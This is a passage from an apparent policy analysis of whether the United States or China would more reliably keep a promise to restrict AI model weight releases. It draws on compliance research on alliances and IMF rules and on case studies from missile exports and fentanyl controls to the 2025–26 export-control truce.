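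Even a small yearly chance of a lapse adds up. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that Beijing lifts the limit, however briefly, and that some developer always has a model ready to release. The chance of four years without a release is then about 66 per cent. The earlier example of a loss that recurs forever required 80 per cent, so Washington should refuse this promise, even though the limit might be in force more than 99 per cent of the time.

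Beijing can impose a limit quickly, which helps it keep its promise. It could stop a company an hour before a planned release, without waiting for a new law or worrying about a First Amendment lawsuit. But it could lift a limit just as quickly, which makes the promise risky to rely on. A statute would partly protect an American limit from such a sudden reversal, but Washington has no such statute.

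Advance notice can do harm for the same reason. ChinaTalk observes that the exclusion for public technology gave companies an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds before the rule became final. The month of public comment that let outsiders respond to the draft also gave developers time to publish. To make a release limit work, a government might have to impose it first and explain it afterwards, as Beijing did with the registration duty.

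Beijing may also want to keep its limits easy to lift. ChinaTalk describes the export catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, and a government that holds a restriction as leverage expects to trade it for something. MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended part of its export controls on the United States in a single sentence, effective the same day. If Beijing treated a limit on weights the same way, it might lift the limit in return for a concession from a third country that wanted Chinese models, or threaten to lift it whenever Washington tightened its chip controls. It might later regret the bargain, but it could not take the weights back the way it reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, when there was a single buyer it could order to give the company up.

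## Do democracies keep their agreements more often?

The comparison so far rests on each government's institutions. Another way to compare the two promises is by how well democracies and autocracies have kept past agreements. If democracies have done better, Beijing would have some reason to trust Washington, even without knowing what explains the difference.

Political scientists have tested this mainly on military alliances and International Monetary Fund (IMF) rules. Many of their studies classify governments with Polity, a dataset that scores countries from −10 to 10 by how openly they choose their leaders and how much other institutions limit those leaders. China has scored −7 for decades. The United States usually scores close to 10, although at the end of 2020 Polity's editors gave it a 5, just below their cutoff for a democracy.

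### Military alliances

Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, measured how long alliances lasted, using data through 1965. Alliances between two democracies lasted longer than alliances between two autocracies or between a democracy and an autocracy. An agreement between the United States and China would belong to the mixed group, so the result gives neither capital an advantage. Many of the democratic alliances were also formed after 1945 against the Soviet Union, and a shared fear might have held them together whatever their members' institutions. Duration is also an indirect measure of reliability, because an alliance can last for decades without anyone asking a member to fight.

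Other researchers looked at whether allies joined in when war came. Early counts suggested that they did so only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) points out that many treaties apply only in specified circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a different war hasn't broken its word. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds, who co-wrote the earlier article, took account of what each treaty required. She found that allies kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time in decisions made between 1816 and 1944.

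Leeds found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their treaties, which favours Washington. Major powers were also more likely to violate them than minor powers, which counts against both capitals. Violations were more common when a country's power or system of government had changed since it signed. AI developers can overtake each other within months, so the balance on which either government based its promise might soon shift.

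The main weakness is that the data stop in 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in "Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War" (2018), and the share of commitments kept fell to 50 per cent overall. It was 66 per cent before 1945 and only 22 per cent afterwards. Among promises of restraint, which most resemble a promise to limit weight releases, states kept 78 per cent of neutrality agreements but 37 per cent of non-aggression pacts. These figures cover only cases in which a war triggered the obligation, so they leave out pacts that nobody was tempted to break.

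Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in "Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies" (2004). They argued that majorities change, so a democratic government may inherit commitments that its supporters never wanted. They found that democracies were less likely than autocracies to intervene on an ally's behalf in wars since the nineteenth century. This favours Beijing, but it is better evidence about willingness to fight than about keeping promises, because an ally can stay out of a war that its treaty doesn't cover without breaking a promise.

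Both findings could be true if democracies promise less. Researchers who compared the texts of alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 found that democracies allied with each other were more likely to promise only consultation. When they did promise to defend one another, they more often limited the conditions under which the promise applied. A country that writes narrow promises will stay out of more wars and also break fewer treaties. An American commitment on weight releases might come with exceptions for research, older models or national security. Washington could then keep every word of the agreement while American companies published models that Beijing had expected it to stop.

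In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied what happened to bilateral alliances between 1919 and 1989 when a new leader depended on different domestic groups from the last one. Such a change made autocracies more likely to end an alliance in breach of its terms, but made no difference in democracies. Leeds and Mattes later worked with Royce Carroll on votes at the United Nations and found a similar pattern, with autocracies' positions shifting more than democracies' after a change of supporters.

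On this evidence, Beijing has less reason to fear the next American election than Washington has to fear a change of regime in Beijing. But a successor from within the Communist Party would probably rely on many of the same groups as Xi, so an ordinary succession need not endanger the promise. The evidence is also a weaker guide to American behavior now, because both parties supported the country's main alliances for much of the period studied and have since moved further apart. An agreement with China on AI would lack the bases, shared military plans and officials that help an alliance outlast the government that made it.

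### Elections or the rule of law?

Polity's score combines elections with limits on the executive, so a study that relies on it alone can't show which makes a promise more reliable. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) separated elections from the rule of law in a study of compliance with Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement. Article VIII requires a government to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. Members choose whether to accept the obligation, but they can't withdraw later. A government running short of dollars would often rather ration them than comply.

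By 1997, 38 IMF members had accepted the rule and had no recorded violations. They included the United States, but also Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Indonesia, though Simmons had only a few years of data for some members. Iceland, a stable democracy, had imposed restrictions in nine of the 14 years since it accepted the rule. China is listed as having broken it, but China had accepted the rule so recently that this is weak evidence of how well it keeps agreements. Simmons also counted every restriction as a violation, without checking whether the IMF's board had approved it.

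To explain the differences, Simmons compared countries that had accepted the rule, using data from 1982 to 1995 and controlling for economic pressure. Simmons measured the rule of law on a six-point scale from a firm that advises investors on political risk. A high score meant strong courts, sound political institutions, orderly succession and citizens who settled disputes through the law. A rise from 2.3 to 5.7 lowered the predicted probability of a violation by 45 percentage points. Democracy had almost no effect once the other factors were held constant, and Simmons's earlier work on a smaller group of countries had linked it with lower compliance. *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), a companion article, also links compliance with the value a government places on the rule of law at home.

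So compliance depends mostly on the rule of law and little on elections. That favours Washington, whose courts are much more independent than Beijing's. But Simmons argues that governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders, who prefer countries that respect property rights and can take their money elsewhere. This makes the result less reassuring for AI, because few investors would leave the United States if Washington let a company publish a model, and some would welcome it.

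### Does signing change anything?

A country may keep an agreement because it signed, or it may have signed because it was going to behave that way anyway, which is called selection. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares selection to testing a drug by letting patients choose whether to take it. The patients who take it differ from those who don't, so a later difference in their health can't be credited to the drug alone.

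Simmons estimated the effect of accepting Article VIII and examined why countries comply with it. Von Stein reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The table shows how much the apparent effect of the commitment depends on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| All signatories against all non-signatories, with no controls | 50 percentage points |
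| Simmons, controlling for economic conditions | up to 27 |
| Von Stein, also allowing for unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing similar countries | 24 |

Von Stein found signs of selection well before countries signed. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. After controlling for other factors, countries due to sign within four years behaved no differently from those that had already signed. The IMF usually urged members to accept the obligation once they had removed most of their restrictions, so it was choosing countries that already complied. Signatories behaved best in the year they signed, and about two years later the share with restrictions had risen a little.

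Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, can't be observed directly. Von Stein used a statistical model to estimate whether these unmeasured factors also made countries less likely to impose restrictions. They did, and von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and also constrain them after they sign. If such a government later faces a crisis, it will try harder to keep its word because it has staked its reputation. Good behaviour before signing might also be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to meet an obligation they took seriously.

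They also attributed most of the fall from 27 to 13 points to other changes in the method, such as how it accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. When they ran von Stein's model without the correction for selection, the effect one year after the last restriction was 16 points, compared with 13 with the correction. They then matched countries that signed with non-signatories that were similar in their record of restrictions, openness to foreign capital and other characteristics. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely to impose restrictions. However, the uncertainty range for that estimate is 4 to 43 points, and matching can't remove differences that nobody measured.

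The dispute matters less to a government receiving a promise than to a scholar of treaties. In the earlier model, Washington should accept a promise if Beijing is likely enough to keep it, whether because of the signature or because Beijing never wanted to release the models. If only willing governments would sign, a signature is itself evidence that a government will comply. But IMF staff reviewed each country's policies every year and urged it to sign when it was ready, and no such body would screen Washington or Beijing. Both leaders could also sign without winning over a legislature, so a government that didn't intend to comply could easily sign.

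### Agreements that ask for little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a broader objection in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996). Other scholars had noticed that countries kept most of their treaties even though punishment was rare, and concluded that enforcement was seldom necessary. Downs and his co-authors replied that most treaties required little more than countries would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it required a large change in behaviour. The deeper the agreement, the more a country gains by cheating and the stronger the punishment must be to deter it.

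The model in this reference gives the same result. Suppose an agreement has a 0.8 chance of surviving each period, which makes future cooperation worth about 5.1, and nobody at home would punish a breach. If the limit is ten trillion parameters and no developer has a model near that size, the temptation t is zero and the government keeps its promise. If the limit is two trillion and a company has just finished a model above it, t might be 10 and the government breaks its promise. The government's institutions are the same in both cases, but a historian who recorded only the first would give it a perfect record.

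Compliance is therefore a poor guide to what an agreement achieves. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* distinguishes compliance from effectiveness because a country can break a demanding rule and still change its behaviour a great deal. A release limit that kept nine out of ten restricted models private could protect much of the other side's market, but it would do less to prevent an attack if the tenth model could help someone carry it out.

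Democracies may have better records partly because they avoid agreements that are hard to keep. *Democratic Self-Selection into Environmental Treaty Design* argues that democratic leaders expect political damage at home if they break a treaty, and so prefer less binding ones. It finds that environmental agreements with a larger share of democratic members were less likely to take a strict legal form. The advantage that the alliance and IMF studies suggest for Washington might therefore shrink if democracies and autocracies had made equally demanding promises. A release limit would require less of the leading American companies, which mostly keep their weights private already, so Beijing would learn little from early American compliance.

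### Evidence since 2020

Nobody appears to have rerun the main tests of democratic reliability on data that include the American withdrawals under Donald Trump. The IMF data end in 1997, and even the extended alliance count ends in 2003. The most relevant recent work is a review of 224 studies on whether treaties achieve their aims, "International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects" (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They found that treaties mostly did not, with those on trade and finance the main exception. In other fields, including security and the environment, enforcement was the only design feature they found that might improve results.

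Simmons's findings come from finance, where treaties seem to work best, so they may not apply to a release limit, which would be partly commercial but mainly about security. The review supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on the need for enforcement. It doesn't show whether Washington's or Beijing's promise is more believable, because it compares treaties rather than types of government.

Another problem with the older statistics is that they count violations, and a government that leaves a treaty by giving the required notice hasn't violated it. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice this way. In "Hello, Goodbye" (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas recorded about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945. They found that conflicts between a country's aims and those of other members explained withdrawals better than nationalism did. Washington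 and Beijing already have conflicting aims, so by this measure neither would be a safe partner.

Lawfully leaving an agreement on weight releases could do the same damage as breaking it, because developers could publish weights as soon as the notice period ended. Beijing would therefore need to know how often the United States leaves agreements as well as how often it breaks them. An updated average for democracies might hardly show a change in American behaviour, since the United States would be one of dozens of countries in it.

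### A promise between two rivals

Countries with the same type of government can differ widely from the average. Iceland and Saudi Arabia each had the opposite record on Article VIII from what its political system would suggest. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found in "Autocracies and International Cooperation" (2014) that single-party regimes were more cooperative than other autocracies. That finding makes Beijing's promise more believable if China still counts as a single-party regime, but the concentration of power under Xi makes this doubtful. Cooperating in general is also easier than keeping a particular promise when keeping it would help a rival.

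Most of the evidence comes from countries with some shared purpose. Allies want to protect each other, and IMF members benefit from a working payments system. Rivals also worry about who gains more, so each might suspect the other of using the agreement to catch up. In Simmons's results, the strongest influence on whether a country broke the rule was what its neighbours did. A large rise in violations within a region increased a country's predicted chance of breaking the rule by 62 percentage points, more than any difference in its institutions. Simmons explains this by competition and by the difficulty of punishing many violators at once. In a two-country agreement, a violator couldn't hide among many others, but competition could still lead one side to follow the other's breach. If one government let a company publish its model weights, developers in the other country would demand the same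 freedom.

### A promise about private companies

The finding that most favours Washington may not apply to a limit on companies. Under the IMF's Article VIII, a government keeps its promise by leaving traders alone, and courts that protect traders from officials help it do so. Under a promise to restrain weight releases, the same courts could free developers from the limit. The rule of law would still help in one way, because companies used to obeying it would normally comply with an order until a judge suspended it. Whether this outweighs the risk from lawsuits depends on how legally secure the order is, which the IMF data don't measure.

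Simmons found that countries with better bureaucracies were more likely to break the IMF rule, since a government needs skilled staff to ration foreign currency. That effect could also reverse for AI weights, because keeping a promise to restrain releases requires staff who can identify a restricted model and stop its release.

Environmental agreements are a closer comparison, because governments often have to control pollution by private companies to keep them. In *Engaging Countries* (1998), Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson studied how the European Union and eight countries, including the United States and China, carried out five environmental accords. They found that administrative and technical capacity, including trained officials with enough authority and money, was crucial to compliance. Both governments have such officials, but Beijing's can act with less fear of being stopped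 in court. This evidence therefore leans towards Beijing on the narrow question of controlling companies, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would remain willing to control them.

### A breach that cannot be reversed

Compliance rates also understate the effect of a single failure. In the IMF data, Singapore imposed restrictions in only one of its 21 years under Article VIII, a compliance rate of about 95 per cent. An importer who couldn't get dollars that year could try again the next. A promise to withhold AI weights would have failed with the same record, because released weights can't be recalled.

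The alliance studies come closer to this, since an ally that doesn't join a war can seldom make up for it later. But the older figure of 75 per cent is below the 80 per cent confidence required in the earlier example of lasting harm. Governments would also have to keep their promise repeatedly, because developers keep finishing new models. If each of four models had an independent 75 per cent chance of being held back, the chance of holding back all four would be only about 32 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of holding back all four, the government would have to be about 95 per cent reliable each time.

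In practice, the tests wouldn't be fully independent. A government that blocked one popular model despite the drawbacks would probably block the next one too, so its chance of passing all four would be higher than this calculation suggests. But the averages don't show how either government would behave the first time one of its own companies had something valuable to release.

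## How both governments have kept comparable promises

A few past promises resemble a promise to restrain AI weight releases more closely than alliances and currency rules do. Averages drawn from those are a poor guide to what a government does when its own companies would profit from a breach. China has promised to restrain its missile exporters, hackers and chemical traders. The United States promised Iran that foreign companies could do business there without facing American penalties. In November 2025 each government suspended export rules that had hurt the other's companies. All of these promises depended on what companies or contractors did and whether a government allowed it, though none concerned a file that anyone can copy.

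### Missile exports, 1991 to 2002

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state-owned companies for helping Pakistan acquire the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. That November, Beijing told Secretary of State James Baker that it would observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime if the sanctions ended. The regime is an informal group of governments that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen confirmed the pledge in a letter in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions the next month. China hadn't joined the regime or signed a treaty, and it had no published list of the missile technology its companies could not sell.

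The two governments then disagreed about whether the pledge covered the M-11. China advertised the missile with a range of about 280 km and an 800 kg warhead, which put it just under the limit. American officials replied that it would fly further with a lighter warhead. By the end of 1992 there were reports that China had shipped 34 of the missiles to Pakistan. The two sides settled the definition only in October 1994, when China agreed not to export missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the limit. A capability threshold for AI models could cause the same argument, since a model that tests below the threshold at release may exceed it after retraining.

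Washington used its intelligence agencies to check compliance, but for years it avoided the obvious conclusion that China had sent complete missiles. In August 1993 it imposed sanctions over missile equipment without formally finding that China had sent complete missiles, a finding that would have required much heavier penalties. The State Department made that finding in November 2000 and waived the penalties in the same announcement. A government has a reason to ask for more proof of a breach when punishing the breach would harm its own interests. In the model, this incentive makes a response less likely even when the injured side knows what happened.

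In exchange for the waiver, Beijing declared that it would not help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish export controls. It issued them 21 months later, in August 2002, days before a senior American diplomat arrived in Beijing. The list of controlled items was close to the regime's own.

Evan Medeiros, a political scientist who later worked on China policy in Barack Obama's White House, argues in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American pressure and incentives did much to produce China's pledges on weapons exports. Beijing saw the missile regime as a club that restricted China's missile sales while its members sold aircraft that could do the same job. George H. W. Bush gave Beijing an example in September 1992, when he approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China stopped attending five-power talks on arms sales to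 the Middle East, and the reported M-11 missile deliveries followed within months. Beijing denied breaking its pledge, so the case for linking the deliveries to the F-16 sale rests on their timing.

The early failures look like unwillingness to keep the promises, because a state-owned company could hardly ship dozens of missiles to another country's army without approval from senior officials. Beijing's ability to enforce its promises mattered more later, as private traders entered the business. American prosecutors accused one of them, Li Fangwei, who worked from the port city of Dalian, of supplying Iran's missile programme for years after the 2002 regulations. But Washington had publicly named him and his companies, which makes it harder to believe that the Chinese police couldn't have stopped him.

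### Commercial hacking, 2015

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. Each side published the pledge in its own account of the visit. The pledge was not legally binding and did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Obama had created a power to sanction foreign hackers that April, and his officials had indicated that they might use it before the visit.

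The best-known measurement is "Redline Drawn" (2016), by the security company FireEye. It counted intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found about 60 in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. This seems a remarkable success for a promise about secret activity.

However, FireEye found that the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May of that year American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and attacking corruption in them, which probably ended some officers' private work for businesses. Von Stein's objection about IMF members therefore applies here too, because Beijing may have promised something it had already begun to do. FireEye also counted only the intrusions it detected, so a group that became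 more careful would have disappeared from the count without stealing any less.

Later American findings were less favorable to China. The US Trade Representative concluded in 2018 that Chinese commercial hacking had continued. That November, a senior National Security Agency official said China was going well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December, US prosecutors charged two members of APT10, a hacking group they linked to the Tianjin office of China's Ministry of State Security. The group had broken into companies that manage other companies' computer networks and used that access to reach those companies' clients. China denied the accusations.

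The two men worked for a technology company in Tianjin, and other cases also involved private companies with links to the state. In 2017 prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec, a cybersecurity company in Guangzhou. One of them had allegedly stolen plans from the American navigation company Trimble in the winter after the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in that indictment, although independent researchers had linked Boyusec to the security ministry.

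When contractors work for both the state and private clients, it is hard to tell whether a government was unwilling or unable to keep its promise. Beijing promised not to "knowingly support" theft, so it could disown a contractor who stole military secrets for the ministry and commercial ones for a client. If the APT10 charges are accurate, though, the security ministry itself took part, and the government broke the promise by choice. The military appears to have reduced its hacking while the ministry expanded its own. Beijing would find it harder to disown a developer's release of weights, because the developer would be a known company and the model would carry its name.

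### Fentanyl, 2018 to 2025

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. At a dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Until then, China had listed them one at a time, and chemists evaded the list by changing a molecule slightly. The new rule defined the class by chemical structure, so new variants were illegal from the start. Chinese agencies announced it on 1 April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May, five months after the dinner.

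Beijing kept to this schedule despite a trade war and a diplomatic crisis. On the day of the dinner, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, at Washington's request. China detained two Canadians within days but did not withdraw the fentanyl promise.

American drug officials reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell to very little. China had done what it promised, but American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, still rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Mexican criminal groups had begun buying precursors (the chemicals from which fentanyl is made) from Chinese suppliers and making the drug themselves. Trump was already complaining in August 2019 that Xi had not stopped the sales.

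Chinese officials found precursors hard to control because tens of thousands of companies make or trade chemicals in China, many precursors have lawful uses, and a supplier can switch to an uncontrolled one. But they were also slow to do what they could. United Nations members voted to control three important precursors in March 2022, and China's own controls on them did not take effect until September 2024.

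Part of the delay was political. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Three days later Beijing suspended cooperation with the United States on narcotics, along with talks on climate change and several other subjects. The class control remained in force, but cooperation on following up tips and pursuing suppliers did not resume until Xi met Joe Biden in California in November 2023. In return, Washington lifted trade restrictions that it had imposed on a Chinese police forensic institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang.

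In early 2025 Trump tried pressure instead, imposing a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and citing the fentanyl trade as the reason. That autumn he halved it in exchange for a new promise from China. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) states that China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others to all countries. On 10 November 2025, the day the tariff cut took effect, China placed controls on 13 chemicals bound for the United States, Mexico and Canada.

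American courts later struck down the emergency tariffs, including what was left of this one. *中國宣布11月10日起續暫停對美國加徵24%關稅 為期兩個月* (羅, 2026) reports that when Beijing extended its own tariff pause in November 2026, its tariff office noted American plans to replace the emergency tariffs under another law and said it would adjust its countermeasures accordingly. The court ruling was good for China, but it also removed an incentive Washington had given Beijing to keep the chemical promise.

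### Sanctions relief for Iran, 2015 to 2018

The best-documented broken American promise of this kind is the nuclear deal with Iran, which China helped to negotiate. In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the United States agreed to stop sanctioning foreign banks, oil companies and manufacturers for doing business there. The deal committed the administration not to reimpose those sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress".

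Obama made the Iran nuclear deal as a non-binding political commitment. He carried out the American side by waiving sanctions that Congress had written into law, and the waivers expired every few months unless the president renewed them. In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton published an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could "revoke such an executive agreement with the stroke of a pen". Obama's supporters were furious at the interference, but Iran had been clearly warned before it agreed to the deal.

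The sanctions relief took effect on 16 January 2016, six months after the nuclear deal, when international inspectors confirmed that Iran had done its part. By then Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Its oil exports recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day by early 2018. The relief had less effect on what companies did. Large European banks stayed away because other American sanctions remained and nobody knew who the next president would be. Boeing agreed to sell 80 aircraft to Iran's national airline but never delivered any.

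Trump had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, and he withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its main limits. He complained that those limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. Companies had up to 180 days to leave Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there, and Iran's oil exports fell below 500,000 barrels a day within about a year of US sanctions returning.

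Washington broke its promise under the Iran nuclear deal entirely by choice. No court or company prevented it from keeping the promise, and the president only had to keep signing the waivers. The breach was also reversible, unlike a weight release. Trump could have restored the sanctions relief, and Iran, which stayed within the limits for another year, could and did start enriching uranium again. Beijing watched this happen as a party to the deal, and Chinese companies were among those that had to choose between Iran and the American market.

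The case is an imperfect precedent for model weights because Trump broke the promise by restricting companies, while keeping an American promise to restrain weight releases would require him to restrict them. An administration that likes imposing controls could in principle find that promise easier to keep. The case is still relevant because one president made the promise through waivers and the next broke it less than 16 months after taking office.

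### The export-control truce of November 2025

The fifth promise is the closest comparison, because both governments suspended export controls simultaneously and in exchange for each other's suspension. It grew out of a quarrel about what an earlier truce allowed. On 29 September 2025, two weeks after negotiators had met in Madrid, the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any business at least half owned by blacklisted companies. This Affiliates Rule covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and weapons), batteries and industrial diamonds. Some of the controls applied to goods that foreigners made abroad with Chinese materials.

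Trump and Xi agreed to the suspensions in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended six export control announcements on 7 November, with immediate effect, until 10 November 2026, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). The American suspension began on 10 November, three days after China's.

Neither government needed a legislature to pause its controls, and neither repealed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office responsible for export controls, set both the start and end of the US pause in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted, and they did not have to invite comments first. China's announcements also had an expiry date, so either government could restore its old controls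 by letting its pause expire.

The two governments also described the bargain differently. The White House wrote that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". The steps China announced were narrower. According to a comparison by the American law firm Pillsbury (2025), China suspended the six announcements and paused, until 27 November 2026, a near-ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The controls China placed on some rare earths in April 2025 stayed in force.

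### What happened when the truce expired

Both suspensions survived the November 2026 deadline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, but the Commerce Department published nothing for weeks, and National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised companies to prepare for the rule's return. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the department issued the extension on 9 November, the day before the rule would have come back. The extension did not change the rule.

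On the same day, China extended the suspension of all six announcements to 10 January, along with pauses on tariffs, port charges and measures against listed American companies, according to UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026). On 24 November it also extended the pause on the gallium near-ban, to 27 January. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) reports that exporters still need an ordinary licence during this pause and that the ban on sales to the American military continues.

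On paper, each side kept its promise for a year and then renewed it for two months. In May 2026 Trade Representative Jamieson Greer gave China a "passing grade" on minerals, but by October he was complaining that they were not arriving in the agreed volume or at the agreed pace. On 6 November he and Bessent pressed their Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, to carry out the Busan commitments in full.

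The size of the shortfall depends on what is counted. Chinese customs data in The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026) show that magnet shipments to the United States averaged about 504 tonnes a month in 2026, about 19 per cent below the 2024 average of 621. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that American rare earth imports were still nearly 75 per cent below pre-restriction levels, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). The larger fall may be concentrated in the metals themselves, several of which still need licences, rather than in finished parts such as magnets. Neither figure proves that officials refused licences, because buyers may have found other suppliers or bought through third countries. China's published promise was also to suspend rules, not to export a set amount.

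Greer said that some parts of the Chinese government were engaged and others "quite bureaucratic", according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*. This forgiving explanation would make the shortfall a problem of ability. But the report on magnets also cites people familiar with the matter who said that Beijing hoped to offer more export licences as a bargaining chip before the September summit, which it could do only if it were able to issue more.

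### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

A week after extending the suspension, the Commerce Department issued new controls on China. Washington had already banned sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could still rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals provided 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

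Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't stay below the limit by spreading its chips over several buildings. Shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, unless they are for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

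The rule took effect on 19 November. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators who already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or until mid-February 2027. The truce runs out on 10 January, so the two governments will have to decide whether to renew it before anyone knows how strictly Washington means to enforce the rule.

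The chip rule did not break any American promise listed in the White House fact sheet on the truce. The list covers tariffs, port charges and the Affiliates Rule, and contains no promise to refrain from new controls. China's commerce ministry nevertheless said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. If that was the deal, the most valuable American promise was never written down, and Beijing had no text to cite when it complained.

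The same thing could happen to a promise about weights. Washington could stop every American release above the threshold while cutting off the chips that Chinese developers need. Beijing would then get everything the agreement specified and still be worse off than it had expected. The companies that lose rented chips under the November rule are among those Beijing would have to restrain under a release limit, so Chinese officials would probably see the two issues as connected.

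Chinese commentators differed on who in Washington was responsible for the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, spoke of American agencies with "different practices". In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. There was certainly pressure, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House had already passed a bill to restrict remote access and that senators wanted tougher laws. But the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the negotiations with China, so the officials who directed the rule must have known about the truce.

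Beijing then extended the gallium pause three days early, passing up its easiest way to retaliate. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that Beijing could have let the pause lapse on 27 November without announcing anything new. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Xi also had his own reasons to keep things calm, with a party congress due in 2027 and another meeting with Trump in December.

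Each government had thus accepted a disappointment and blamed the other's bureaucracy, or let others blame it. This preserved the truce and also showed each government that the other would tolerate a lot.

### Speed and the causes of failure

| Promise | Time taken to carry it out | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, missile exports | Nearly 11 years to published regulations | Reported M-11 shipments to Pakistan | Will, later also ability |
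| China, commercial hacking | Unclear, as intrusions were already falling | Hacking for commercial gain continued | Probably will |
| China, fentanyl | 5 months | Trade moved to precursors, and cooperation stopped for 15 months | Ability for precursors, will for the suspension |
| United States, Iran sanctions | 6 months | Withdrawal after nearly 28 months | Will |
| Both, export controls | 8 days for China, 11 for the United States | Fewer minerals than Washington expected, and new chip controls | Probably will on both sides |

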